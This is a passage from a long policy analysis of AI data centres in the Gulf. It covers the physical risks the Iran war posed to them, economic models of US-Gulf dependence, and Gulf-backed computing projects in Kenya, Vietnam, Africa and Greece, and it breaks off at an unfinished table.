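The US military and Gulf banks rent computing from the same companies. The military's $9 billion cloud contract covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Maven, its AI system for intelligence and targeting, runs on Amazon's cloud. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which also runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran.

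Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that the Amazon infrastructure hosting Gulf banks and civil services was processing American targeting data at the same time. That may be true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but nobody has shown it for the buildings Iran hit. Amazon has data centers on several continents, and a military job on its cloud could have run in any of them.

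The law gives little protection to buildings with both military and civilian uses. A legal expert told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, an entire facility can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action. An attacker must still weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians, and RUSI doubts that the strikes would have passed this test even if the sites had hosted military work.

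A bank or ministry should therefore ask its operator whether armed forces use the same building. The answer may be hard to get, since cloud companies don't publish where each client's work runs. Even a purely civilian site could be a target, because the strikes were probably also meant to scare off investors and disrupt daily life, according to RUSI.

### How to test a site

| Test | What to find out | Usual mistake |
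|---|---|---|
| Distance from threats | Which weapons can reach the site, and what military targets are nearby | Checking only the distance to the enemy's border |
| Power and cooling | Whether one strike could cut both the main supply and the backup | Counting two lines from one substation as two supplies |
| Copies of data | Whether a usable copy exists outside the war zone | Treating a second zone as a second region |
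| Air defense | Who operates it and how many interceptors are left | Reading a 95 percent interception rate as 95 percent safety |
| Cables | Which routes they take and whether ships can repair them | Counting cables that share a route as separate |
| Insurance | Whether the policy covers war, and at what price | Assuming that ordinary property insurance will pay |

Stargate UAE rates poorly on distance because it is within Iranian range and close to an American base. Its power supply partly depends on plants that serve the rest of the country. Soliman (2026) warns in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that if the United States bombed Iran's power plants, Iran would almost certainly attack those in the Gulf. On-site backup generators would help until their fuel ran out.

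Copies protect some users more than others. OpenAI can run its models elsewhere, so it would lose capacity but not the models in a strike on Abu Dhabi. An Emirati ministry could lose its records unless it had a copy abroad. Rules that keep financial data inside a country can also stop banks from moving it in a crisis, as Computer Weekly's *AI infrastructure investment in the Middle East enters a new geopolitical reality* points out. Banks therefore need their regulator's permission before the emergency.

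Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible". He reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and that about 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones did not hit anything.

The chance of protecting one site through a whole campaign is much lower than the chance of stopping one drone. If 253 of 5,208 drones got through, each drone had a 4.9 percent chance of doing so. A site's chance of escaping all of *n* drones is then 0.951 to the power *n*, which is about 50 percent for 14 drones and 8 percent for 50. Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly, since defenders guard valuable places more closely and a large wave can overwhelm them. A single drone would also damage one building rather than a whole campus, but Epoch AI estimates that a 100 MW building with its chips costs about $3.8 billion. The average also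 doesn't show the worst cases, such as the drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on March 1, which went undetected according to a US Army report described by Ya Libnan.

Cables matter most for sites that sell to foreigners. The consultant Lina Tayara writes in Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* that five major cables cross the Strait of Hormuz on one narrow route through Omani waters. Repair ships have largely stopped working there. The UAE has an advantage over Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait because its eastern coast lies outside the strait, but traffic from there to Europe usually goes through the Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies launched an offensive in September. Gulf governments are also paying for overland lines through Syria and Iraq, which have their own risks. If all the sea cables failed, Stargate UAE could still serve Emirati ministries, but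 it could not reach most of the billions of foreign users that G42 hopes to serve.

Standard property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) assumes a yearly premium of 0.5 percent of a site's capital cost. That would be about $190 million a year for the first gigawatt, as much as the owners would save if electricity were almost two cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper.

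Just Security also assumes a six-month delay and a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment. Under these conditions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, so the delay alone would remove the UAE's advantage in speed by raising its time to about 28 months.

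### Splitting the five-gigawatt campus

In September, six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE was likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with some added protection. Officials were considering underground buildings, and chambers inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah for the most sensitive data, including the military's. Other measures under discussion included interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

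Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented the same news as an Iranian victory. This is an overstatement, because Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to approval, and none of its sources said the UAE was giving up the five gigawatts.

Splitting the campus protects mainly against failures that several buildings share. If 50 halls depend on one substation or one set of cooling pipes, a few hits could stop them all, whereas a drone that hits one hall does about the same damage wherever the hall stands. The new sites would need separate power lines to gain this benefit. Defending every site individually would also cost more, because each would need its own guards and perhaps its own interceptors. The alternative is to rely on the national air defenses, which Soliman says could prove costlier and riskier.

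Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost. Tayara expects security measures to add 15 to 20 percent to the capital cost of new Gulf data centers. If that share applied to the whole price, including chips, the remaining four gigawatts would cost $23 billion to $30 billion more. The actual increase is probably smaller, because strengthening a building doesn't raise the price of its chips.

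Splitting computing across distant sites would hurt training more than inference, because training chips have to be close together. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* warns that a split would make training runs longer and more expensive. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel 100 meters through glass fiber. It takes about a millisecond to travel the roughly 200 km from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah, which is 2,000 times as long. Developers can redesign a training run so that distant sites exchange results less often, but this usually wastes some computing power.

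The size of the largest site would therefore limit the largest efficient training run. If the UAE split the campus into 25 sites of 200 MW, that run could use only 4 percent of the total power, though each site would still hold about 103,000 GB300 chips. If it chose five sites of a gigawatt each, it would lose little. For inference, an extra millisecond is negligible next to the 25 to 40 milliseconds that Soliman gives for a round trip between the Gulf and South Asia. The UAE has publicly justified the campus mostly by inference, so it could probably split the campus without much harm to that purpose.

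### Protection as a form of dependence

Announcements of Gulf data centers name the chips and the partners but not who defends the sites. The UAE's main systems against ballistic missiles, Patriot and THAAD, are American. A long war uses up interceptors, and Washington has to divide new ones among its own forces, Israel and several Gulf states. The UAE's higher status in export law makes some military items easier to buy but does not guarantee delivery. A US government that wanted to pressure Abu Dhabi could delay interceptors as well as chips, and during a war the interceptors would matter sooner.

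American companies depend on the UAE in turn. OpenAI and Oracle need the UAE to stay out of a war or to keep their site working through one. They control neither, and the UAE doesn't fully control them either. The United States supplies the UAE's chips and air defense, but it also started the war that put the country's data centers in danger. According to Farsakh, it did not meaningfully consult Gulf governments before it began the strikes on Iran.

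The war offers little support for the UAE's hope that American data centers would bring American protection. Allied forces intercepted most of Iran's attacks, but they were also defending American bases, and Iran could still hit Amazon's Bahrain sites more than four months after the first strikes. By late June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026).

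### Whether the case for building still stands

Farsakh argues that close alignment with Washington made the Gulf a target. The UAE, which had tied itself most closely to the United States and Israel, suffered heavier attacks than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. He expects Gulf governments to seek more autonomy, with Qatar and Kuwait as models.

The pattern fits the attacks better than it fits the economic damage. Qatar and Kuwait kept some distance from Washington, but this did not protect them from the strait's closure. Farsakh cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink their economies by as much as 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the UAE and 3 percent for Saudi Arabia. Strikes also halted Qatar's gas production.

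Soliman thinks the case for building in the Gulf is intact, because the region still has state money, cheap energy and a good location. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion. But Iran has already hit data centers in two Gulf states, while China has not bombed Taiwan's factories. Taiwan's customers also have few other suppliers, whereas a company that rents computing can often switch to another location. Soliman repeated his argument on July 16 in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, two days before Iran began its July strikes on Amazon's Bahrain sites.

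Farsakh also thinks that Gulf governments will keep investing in technology, so the two authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most decisions since March support this view. Construction of Stargate UAE has continued, and Humain broke ground at Oxagon in September. Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion venture with Qatar, though some of that money is going to Britain. The UAE's ambassador said in May that his country was "not hedging" and was increasing its commitment to American technology.

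Private money has been more cautious. In Bloomberg's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026), an adviser to data center operators said that local investors were undeterred but some international ones preferred to wait. Soliman himself said some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war developed. He expected projects to pick up once the outlook was clearer, but the ceasefire collapsed less than two months later.

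Gulf investors are also putting more money abroad. MGX has increased its stake in a data center project near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral, and Core42 leased its Minneapolis site during the war. These investments fit Farsakh's prediction of more autonomy, although Core42 was already expanding in the United States before the war and investors often diversify for ordinary reasons. So far the Gulf states have sought safety by spreading out their sites and investments while keeping their American suppliers.

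The state-funded projects are weak evidence that the Gulf still makes commercial sense, since governments can accept lower returns for political reasons. Amazon's next steps will be better evidence because it answers to shareholders. It is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but it has promised customers in Bahrain only another update in early 2027.

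## Measuring who depends more on whom

The UAE and its American suppliers could each hurt the other by ending the relationship. Officials often call this "interdependence", as if both sides were equally dependent. Political scientists and economists have developed ways to test whether they are.

### From Hirschman to a theory of coercion

The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945, after studying how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbors. He accepted that both sides gain from trade, but argued that if one side would lose much more from ending it, that side will make concessions to keep it going. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, sum up his point as benefits can be mutual without being symmetrical. Hirschman advised small countries not to let any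 one great power take too large a share of their trade.

Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, argue that power comes from the difference between the two sides' losses. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change hurts before anyone adjusts, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after a country has changed its policies and found alternatives. Soviet grain purchases between 1972 and 1975 pushed up American food prices, so the United States was sensitive to them. But the Soviet Union was more vulnerable, because its main alternative to buying grain was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat, while the United States could store its grain or give more away as aid.

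A high import share shows only sensitivity. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore for aluminum, but Keohane and Nye point out that its vulnerability depends on the cost and delay of finding substitutes. Likewise, the vulnerability of a Gulf state that buys nearly all its AI chips from Nvidia depends on the cost of switching to Chinese suppliers.

Some countries also have power because of their position in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that global networks tend to develop hubs, a few points that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect, if it has the laws and agencies to do so. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both with the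 messaging system that banks use for international transfers, but with the internet, the United States could collect information and lacked the legal means to cut other countries off.

The United States now has legal tools to control access to AI, including chip licenses and orders like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The reporting duties on G42 and Humain and the November rule on remote access also give American officials information about who uses Gulf computers. The American hub is partly foreign, because American companies design most advanced AI chips but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, according to Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025). The Gulf is far from being a hub, since the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind leading AI systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

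Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger turned these ideas into a formal model of economic coercion. A state gives in to a demand only if complying would hurt it less than losing the relationship, so the harm from that loss limits what the other side can extract. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), they distinguish threats not to sell, which work when the buyer has few substitutes, from threats not to buy, which work when the seller has few other customers. Sanctions on Russian oil were less effective than their designers hoped because China and India kept buying it.

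### The formula for losing a supplier

Suppose a country buys AI chips from several suppliers whose products are imperfect substitutes. Economists summarize the prices it pays in an index P, where P^(1 − sigma) is a sum with one term for each supplier. Sigma measures how easily buyers switch between suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others, buyers cut their relative purchases from it by about sigma percent.

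Each supplier's fraction of the sum equals its share of spending, s. If that supplier leaves, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of its old size. Solving for P gives the factor by which costs rise:

cost multiplier = (1 − s)^(−1/(sigma − 1))

With a 90 percent supplier and sigma = 3, the multiplier is 0.1^(−1/2), or about 3.2.

| Share of the supplier that leaves | Multiplier, sigma = 3 | Multiplier, sigma = 6 |
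|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.01 |

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. At 1.78, losing a supplier with a 90 percent share would multiply costs by about 19. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI chips. Nvidia's software lock-in is a reason to expect a figure below 6, so 3 is a plausible guess.

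The multiplier applies to the price of chips, not to the whole economy. If chips make up 1 percent of a country's spending on inputs and keep that share, multiplying their price by 3.2 raises total costs by about 1.2 percent.

The table shows that a supplier's multiplier falls most sharply when the supplier loses share from a near-monopoly. With sigma at 3, cutting its share from 95 to 85 percent lowers the multiplier from 4.5 to 2.6, while a cut from 60 to 50 percent lowers it only from 1.6 to 1.4. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a tenth of the market can protect a medium-sized country from most coercion. They point to Russia, which suffered less from the financial sanctions of 2022 because it had built its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. Its energy income presumably also helped.

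This advice works better for AI models than for chips, because a Gulf state that gets 10 percent of its chips from Huawei would still struggle to replace the other 90 percent.

Clayton and colleagues also argue that a dominant state can gain by credibly limiting its own power, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. G42's license-free status lasts only a short time, so it does not credibly limit US power and gives the UAE more reason to build alternatives.

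### Applying it in both directions

No public source gives the American share of the UAE's AI chips or the Gulf's share of an American lab's computing power. The table below therefore combines earlier evidence with assumptions. The lab figures are for a hypothetical company that uses 20 GW worldwide, including its Gulf sites.

| Who loses what | Share | Found or assumed | Sigma = 3 | Sigma = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
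| UAE loses American chips | 95% | Assumed; worldwide, Nvidia makes about 96% of the computing power that it and Huawei produce together | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| UAE loses American models | 80% | Assumed | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI loses Stargate UAE as it stood in November 2026 | 0% | Found | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI loses the finished first gigawatt | 5% | Assumed | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| One lab loses all five gigawatts | 25% | Assumed | 1.15 | 1.06 |
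| OpenAI loses its Gulf investors | 15% | Found, as an upper limit for 2026 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

The UAE has more to lose under every assumption here. Even if chips were easy to replace (sigma = 6) and data center sites were hard to replace (sigma = 3), the Gulf would have to host about 70 percent of a lab's computing power before the lab's multiplier matched the UAE's 1.8. A lab is very unlikely to put that much there, so the ranking does not depend on the guess of 5 percent.

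Abu Dhabi could also threaten to stop buying chips, but that would have little effect. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE needs only about 1.7 percent of the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, and Nvidia could sell those chips to someone else.

A country's loss also has to be compared with the loss to the country making the threat. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) defines power as the percentage loss in the target's economy for each percent the aggressor loses. Below 1, the aggressor loses more than the target, and the threat may not be believable. If AI computing is 1 percent of spending in both economies, sigma is 3 and the Gulf hosts 5 percent of American companies' computing power, a complete break would raise costs by about 1.5 percent in the UAE and 0.03 percent in the United States. American power over the UAE would be nearly 60, and Emirati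 power over the United States about 0.02.

A single company is much more exposed to a loss of computing power than its country is. OpenAI's business depends on computing power, so losing a quarter of its supply would seriously hurt the company even if it barely affected the American economy. The UAE would therefore do better to use its leverage on OpenAI or Oracle, which might then lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf.

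### What the formula leaves out

The model's largest omission is time. It assumes that buyers have already finished rearranging their purchases, and Clayton and colleagues leave "time to build" to later research. In the first months, a break could hurt the American side more, because installed chips keep running after an export ban, while a host can take a whole site offline the same day by cutting its power.

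If OpenAI lost 5 percent of its computing power for 18 months, roughly the time the first 200 MW has taken to build, it would lose 7.5 percent of one year's computing. If the UAE's own chips failed at 5 percent a year with no replacements, it would take about 21 months to lose the same share of a year's computing. This comparison leaves out the growth that the UAE would miss, and Washington could respond within hours by cutting off American models. Still, the UAE would have a short period of leverage, provided it had local models ready.

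The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell any quantity at the old price. Huawei cannot, so 4.5 understates how badly the loss of chips would affect the UAE. American labs have a similar problem, since a replacement site may wait years for a grid connection.

The formula also leaves out security. Washington can threaten to withhold chips, models and interceptors together, and such joint threats are stronger than separate ones, according to Clayton and colleagues. Keohane and Nye note that economic pressure can provoke a military response, as when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after the American embargo of 1940–41. The UAE is very unlikely to attack the United States, which protects it, but it could restrict American use of Al Dhafra Air Base. Losing the base might hurt the American military more than losing the data center would hurt OpenAI.

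Prestige can weaken or strengthen a Gulf state's bargaining position. Gulf rulers have presented AI as the successor to oil, so a half-empty AI campus would embarrass them as well as lose money, which gives Washington more leverage. But a ruler who has staked his reputation on independence may also accept heavy losses to avoid looking weak. Keohane and Nye cite North Vietnam, which was more willing to suffer than the far stronger United States. They also note that a small state may be more united than a large one. Abu Dhabi's ruling family controls both G42 and the national security apparatus, while the American departments that handle chip exports disagree in public.

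A deeper objection is that unequal dependence may not produce political influence at all. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, a 1988 article, uses bargaining theory to make this case. If the United States has already used its advantage to get high prices and large investments, it has nothing left to trade for a political favor. A political concession makes sense only if both sides prefer it to a different split of the money. G42's break with Huawei fits that condition, because Washington probably gained more from it than G42 lost. The UAE would lose far more by giving up all trade with China, and an analyst cannot tell from the formula alone whether it would agree to do so.

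### Does the host gain power once the plant is built?

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company starts with more bargaining power because it has the money and skills and could invest elsewhere. Then it builds a mine or develops an oil field, which it cannot move. The host government learns the business, sees the profits leaving the country, and demands higher taxes or takes over the operation. The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s fitted this account.

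The company's alliances affect the outcome. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe two American copper companies that Chile nationalized in 1971. Kennecott had built local and foreign alliances and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no local allies and got nothing. Investment treaties have since made such takeovers harder. Sauvant and Wells, in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, write that governments can no longer easily renegotiate a resource contract that turns out too generous, so they must get the first contract right.

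High-technology companies have mostly kept their power. Eden and colleagues cite studies in which manufacturers held on to their ownership shares because the host country still wanted their next products. Mexico's bargaining position with foreign carmakers was strongest at the start, when they wanted to enter its market, and the companies gained power once they had ties to local suppliers.

Data centers combine the two patterns. The land, building and power connection stay useful for decades and cannot leave the country, which favors the host, as in Vernon's account. The chips, however, age within years. If they last five years, a one-gigawatt site filled with GB300s needs about 103,000 new chips a year to replace old ones, or around 60,000 of the larger Rubin chips. The GB300 figure is close to the 100,000 chips a year that Epoch AI infers from the reported export agreements, so most of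 the allowance could go to replacement.

Bargaining power therefore shifts in cycles. The host is strongest just after a large delivery, when it has years of computing power available and the tenant has expensive equipment in its territory. Its position weakens as the chips age and the next order approaches. G42's status expires in April 2027, before most of the chips for the first gigawatt are due, so American leverage will be near its peak at that point.

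It also matters who paid. G42 reportedly put some of its own money into Stargate UAE's halls, which are designed around Nvidia's racks. In Vernon's account, a host government could seize a foreign company's mine and keep digging. If the UAE seized Oracle's computers, it would get ageing machines without updates or spare parts, and nobody would license new ones for the building. A tenant like Oracle is therefore much less exposed than an oil company was.

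### Is compute the new oil?

CSIS finds that compute resembles oil in that both need huge investments before they earn anything, both serve armies as well as civilians, and governments restrict exports of both. But an oil embargo can work through control of a few fields or shipping lanes, whereas compute has several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers. CSIS therefore thinks that nobody can dominate compute as producers once dominated oil, though a country can still exploit any one of these chokepoints.

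Ownership of the chokepoints favors Washington, because chips and the leading models are the scarcest links and the Gulf controls neither. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out that foreign oil companies came to the Middle East for a resource the host already had, whereas AI companies bring the resource with them and present it as something that can be "grown" in every country. The closest equivalent to oil in a Gulf data center is its power supply, but other countries can generate electricity too.

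A government that stops pumping oil can sell the same barrel next year, but an hour of unused chip time is lost for good. That loss strengthens the host's threat to close a site if American companies own the chips, but it hurts the host if G42 or Humain owns them.

Oil shortages in the 1970s brought rapid price rises and long lines at American gasoline stations because other producers could not replace the lost supply at once, even though barrels from different countries are nearly interchangeable. A high sigma can therefore understate the harm of losing one supplier. American labs may face the same problem with data centers. Even if sites seem interchangeable, labs could struggle to replace lost capacity quickly when every grid has a queue for new connections.

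Yew and colleagues argue that oil concessions, contracts that gave foreign companies exclusive rights to a territory, weakened the host's authority over its own land. They see a similar risk when foreign companies sell "sovereign" AI. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", where foreign governments and companies would keep their data under their own laws. The Gulf states would give up some legal control to attract customers, much as they once did to attract oil companies. Unlike the concessions, a digital embassy would leave the host free to offer the same terms to many customers.

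CSIS expects computing power to tie Washington to the Gulf more closely than American policymakers now acknowledge. That could happen if the Gulf came to host a quarter or more of American AI computing. At the shares that look plausible today, Gulf computing capacity would be useful to American companies but not essential.

The balance of dependence differs between the Gulf monarchies and between stages of the supply chain. Saudi Arabia and Qatar depend on the same American chips as the UAE, but American companies have less to lose in those two countries. This gives them less leverage than the UAE, though their smaller programs also leave them less exposed.

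| Link | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Own supply; financed plants cover the first gigawatt, not all five | Own supply; Humain has a loan for grid connections of up to 1 GW | Ample gas, but no named sites |
| Buildings | G42 builds; first 200 MW nearly finished | Humain builds; 100 MW under way at Oxagon | No large site visible; MEEZA is the local partner |
| Chips | American; G42's license-free status ends in April 2027 | American; Humain limited to 35,000 and its license can be revoked | American; up to 300,000 agreed, with licenses still to come |
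| Operation | Oracle and OpenAI at Stargate UAE; Core42 and Microsoft elsewhere | Humain and its tenants, such as Nebius | QAI for up to a third of the chips, American companies for the rest |
| Models | OpenAI's, with Falcon, Jais and K2 Think as local options | ALLaM, plus DeepSeek at Aramco | Fanar for Arabic |
| Stakes in American labs | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through MGX | $3 billion put into xAI | Anthropic, through its sovereign fund |
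| Protection | American interceptors; heavily attacked in 2026 | Less heavily attacked than the UAE | Less heavily attacked, but strikes halted gas production |
| Leverage over American companies | Some, mostly in the first months after a break | Little until tenants move in | Very little until a site exists |

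## Tracing which countries would rely on Gulf capacity

The Gulf states are the weaker side in their bargain with Washington, but they could be the stronger side in dealings with poorer countries that rent computing from them. Talal Al Kaissi, who heads G42's cloud company Core42, said in Khaleej Times' *Build it and they will come* (2026) that without its own capacity a state has to "rent compute and become dependent on someone else". He was arguing that the UAE should build, but his point applies equally to a ministry in Nairobi that rents from Core42.

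### Whether distance matters

Al Kaissi also said that 3.9 billion people live within 3,200 km of the UAE and can get its services with very little delay. The population figure looks too high. The largest countries in that circle, India, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Egypt, Iran and Turkey, have about 2.2 billion people together. Smaller countries bring the total to roughly 2.6 billion, or a third of the world. Dhaka, Kolkata, Lagos and all of China's big cities lie outside. The circle would need a radius of about 5,000 km to hold half of the world's people.

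The mistake has little effect on the delay. A signal takes about 1 millisecond (ms) to travel 200 km through glass fiber, so it needs about 16 ms for 3,200 km. Real cables follow coasts and detour around borders, so the last column below allows for a route twice as long as the straight line.

| From Abu Dhabi to | Straight-line distance | Round trip, straight line | Round trip, route twice as long |
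|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Athens | 3,300 km | 33 ms | 66 ms |
| Nairobi | 3,400 km | 34 ms | 68 ms |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 5,700 km | 57 ms | 114 ms |

A model that writes 60 words a second needs five seconds for a 300-word answer, so even the longer route to Nairobi adds little more than 1 percent to the wait. Live voice translation is more sensitive to delay, but for most office work, being close is a weak selling point for the Gulf. Serving Nairobi from Frankfurt, about 6,300 km away, instead of from the Gulf would add only about 30 ms to the straight-line round trip.

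Other obstacles keep far more people from using AI. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that about 36 percent of Africans used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. One gigabyte of mobile data costs around 5 percent of average monthly income. New undersea cables bring plenty of capacity to the ports, but much of it never reaches inland towns. A data center in Abu Dhabi solves none of these problems, and relying on it adds the risk that a cable along the route fails or is attacked.

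Laws on where data must be kept can stop companies from using Gulf data centers for that data, however fast the connection is. Nigeria's central bank recently required companies to keep regulated payment data in the country, which set off a rush for local data centers, according to an official of the African Export-Import Bank quoted in Gulf News' *Demand tops $1bn for UAE's AI for Development initiative in Africa*.

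### Which projects exist

Gulf companies have announced computing projects on several continents. Four things distinguish the real ones: a signed binding contract, a site, a customer that has promised to pay, and an announcement that names the supplier of the chips or cloud service. A "framework agreement" or "memorandum" doesn't count as a binding contract.

| Project | Binding contract | Site | Paying user | Named supplier | Status in late 2026 |
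|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: Microsoft and G42 | None reported | Olkaria, no ground broken | Talks over guarantees broke down | Microsoft's Azure cloud | Stalled |
| Vietnam: G42, FPT and Viet Thai | Framework agreement | Three planned | Up to $1 billion promised, buyers not public | None for chips | No construction reported |
| Africa: UAE's $1 billion program | Some financing under way | None public | African governments that borrow | Emirati exporters | A little over 10 percent in use |
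| Greece: G42 | Initial agreements | None public | None reported | None reported | Exploring |

**Kenya** has the longest record. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data center at Olkaria, where Kenya gets geothermal power. It was to open by May 2026 at about 100 MW and grow to as much as 1 GW. The partners never broke ground. President William Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying the site would need a third of the country's roughly 3,000 MW of installed capacity, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

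His arithmetic fits only the full gigawatt. With cooling, the first 100 MW would need about 118 MW, or 4 percent of installed capacity, so a shortage of power doesn't explain why the first phase failed to start. Money is a better explanation. Microsoft and G42 asked the government to pay for a fixed amount of computing every year, and the talks collapsed when Kenya couldn't guarantee as much as they wanted, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *Microsoft's African data center falters on payment demands* (2026). Semafor found that Kenya's Treasury had not approved the project. John Tanui, the senior official at the information ministry, said the project had "not failed or withdrawn". In September, Whitehead still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026).

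In **Vietnam**, too, the announcement is ahead of the actual work. In February 2026 G42 signed a framework agreement with FPT, Vietnam's largest IT services company, and the Viet Thai Group, which is better known for coffee shops and retail. G42 said that "consumption commitments" of up to $1 billion backed the plan. These are promises to buy computing, so the figure is not an amount that G42 has agreed to invest. The Business Times' *Abu Dhabi's G42 leads US$1 billion data centre project in Vietnam* noted that the partners gave no timeline or computing capacity. They also still needed Vietnamese approval for public cloud services.

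On December 3, 2026, a joint venture between Singapore's Sembcorp and the Vietnamese developer BB Holding broke ground on a data center in Ho Chi Minh City, starting construction before its competitor G42. *Vietnam's data center ambitions take shape* (Ganglani, 2026) describes it as the first foreign-backed data center of its size to begin construction in the country. The $480 million project is to supply 60 MW in the first half of 2029. The chairman of another Vietnamese developer listed the country's obstacles as electricity, international connections and American limits on chip imports. G42 faces the same obstacles. Its license-free status covers chips in the UAE, so it doesn't help G42 bring chips to Vietnam.

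**The Africa program** is the only one of the four that seems to be spending money. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi announced it in November 2025 at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and officials promised access to computing power along with projects in health, farming and education. *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa* (Ghanem, 2025) cited an estimate that the UAE had 6,400 MW of AI capacity. That figure must include planned sites, since the country's data centers together draw only a few hundred megawatts on average.

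A year later, an official of the Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX) said inquiries had passed $1 billion and more than 10 percent of the money was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The inquiries she described came from Emirati exporters looking for financing, so they don't measure African demand. Ten percent is about $100 million, which would buy about 8 MW if all of it went into chips at the price Humain's lenders are paying. Much of it will probably go to software and other services.

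Accounts of the program also disagree about who pays. Sultan Al Shamsi, an Emirati assistant minister, said in The Standard's *How UAE's Sh130 billion AI initiative could transform African economies* that the program is "not provided as a traditional loan". According to Gulf News, ADEX's main tool is buyer's credit, in which an Emirati company signs a contract with an African buyer, the buyer brings in its government, and ADEX lends to that government. The ADEX description is more useful because it comes from the office that makes the loans. An African state that accepts such a loan owes Abu Dhabi money even if the AI service later stops.

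**Greece** is at the earliest stage. G42 signed initial agreements there in October 2026 to explore AI infrastructure, along with others on government services, life sciences and smart cities, according to *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026).

In France, the Gulf is mainly an investor, through MGX's stake in the data center project near Paris. French users of that site would rely on computers in France, so the project does not make France dependent on Gulf capacity. The same applies to any site a Gulf company builds abroad. If G42 finishes its Vietnamese data centers, Vietnam will depend on G42 as an operator, but the data centers would keep running if a missile hit Abu Dhabi.

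As far as public reports show, no foreign government yet runs an essential service on computers in the Gulf through any of these projects, so the reliance that Gulf officials describe is a forecast.

### Double dependence, with Kenya as the example

A country that rents computing in Abu Dhabi relies on the UAE, which hosts the machines, and on the United States, which decides whether the operator can get chips for them. The customer has no agreement with the United States and may not know the terms of the one that covers its supplier. If the license-free status of G42 and Core42 lapses in April 2027, a Kenyan ministry renting from Core42 could be unable to add capacity.

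The November 2026 rule on remote access adds two easily overlooked risks for customers. Its limit on computing for Chinese companies covers a single data center or several "linked data centers" that share work, according to National Law Review. G42 wants to connect its sites in different countries into what it calls an Intelligence Grid. If Washington treated those sites as linked, Chinese companies' use of a site in one country could count toward the limit for a site in another. The US Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA.

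Suppose Kenya's tax authority rented an American model from Core42 to answer taxpayers' questions. The table compares this with renting from Microsoft in South Africa, where Microsoft has had data centers since 2019, and with running an open-weight model on a few racks in Nairobi.

| Who could interrupt the service | Core42 in Abu Dhabi | Microsoft in South Africa | Open-weight model in Nairobi |
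|---|---|---|---|
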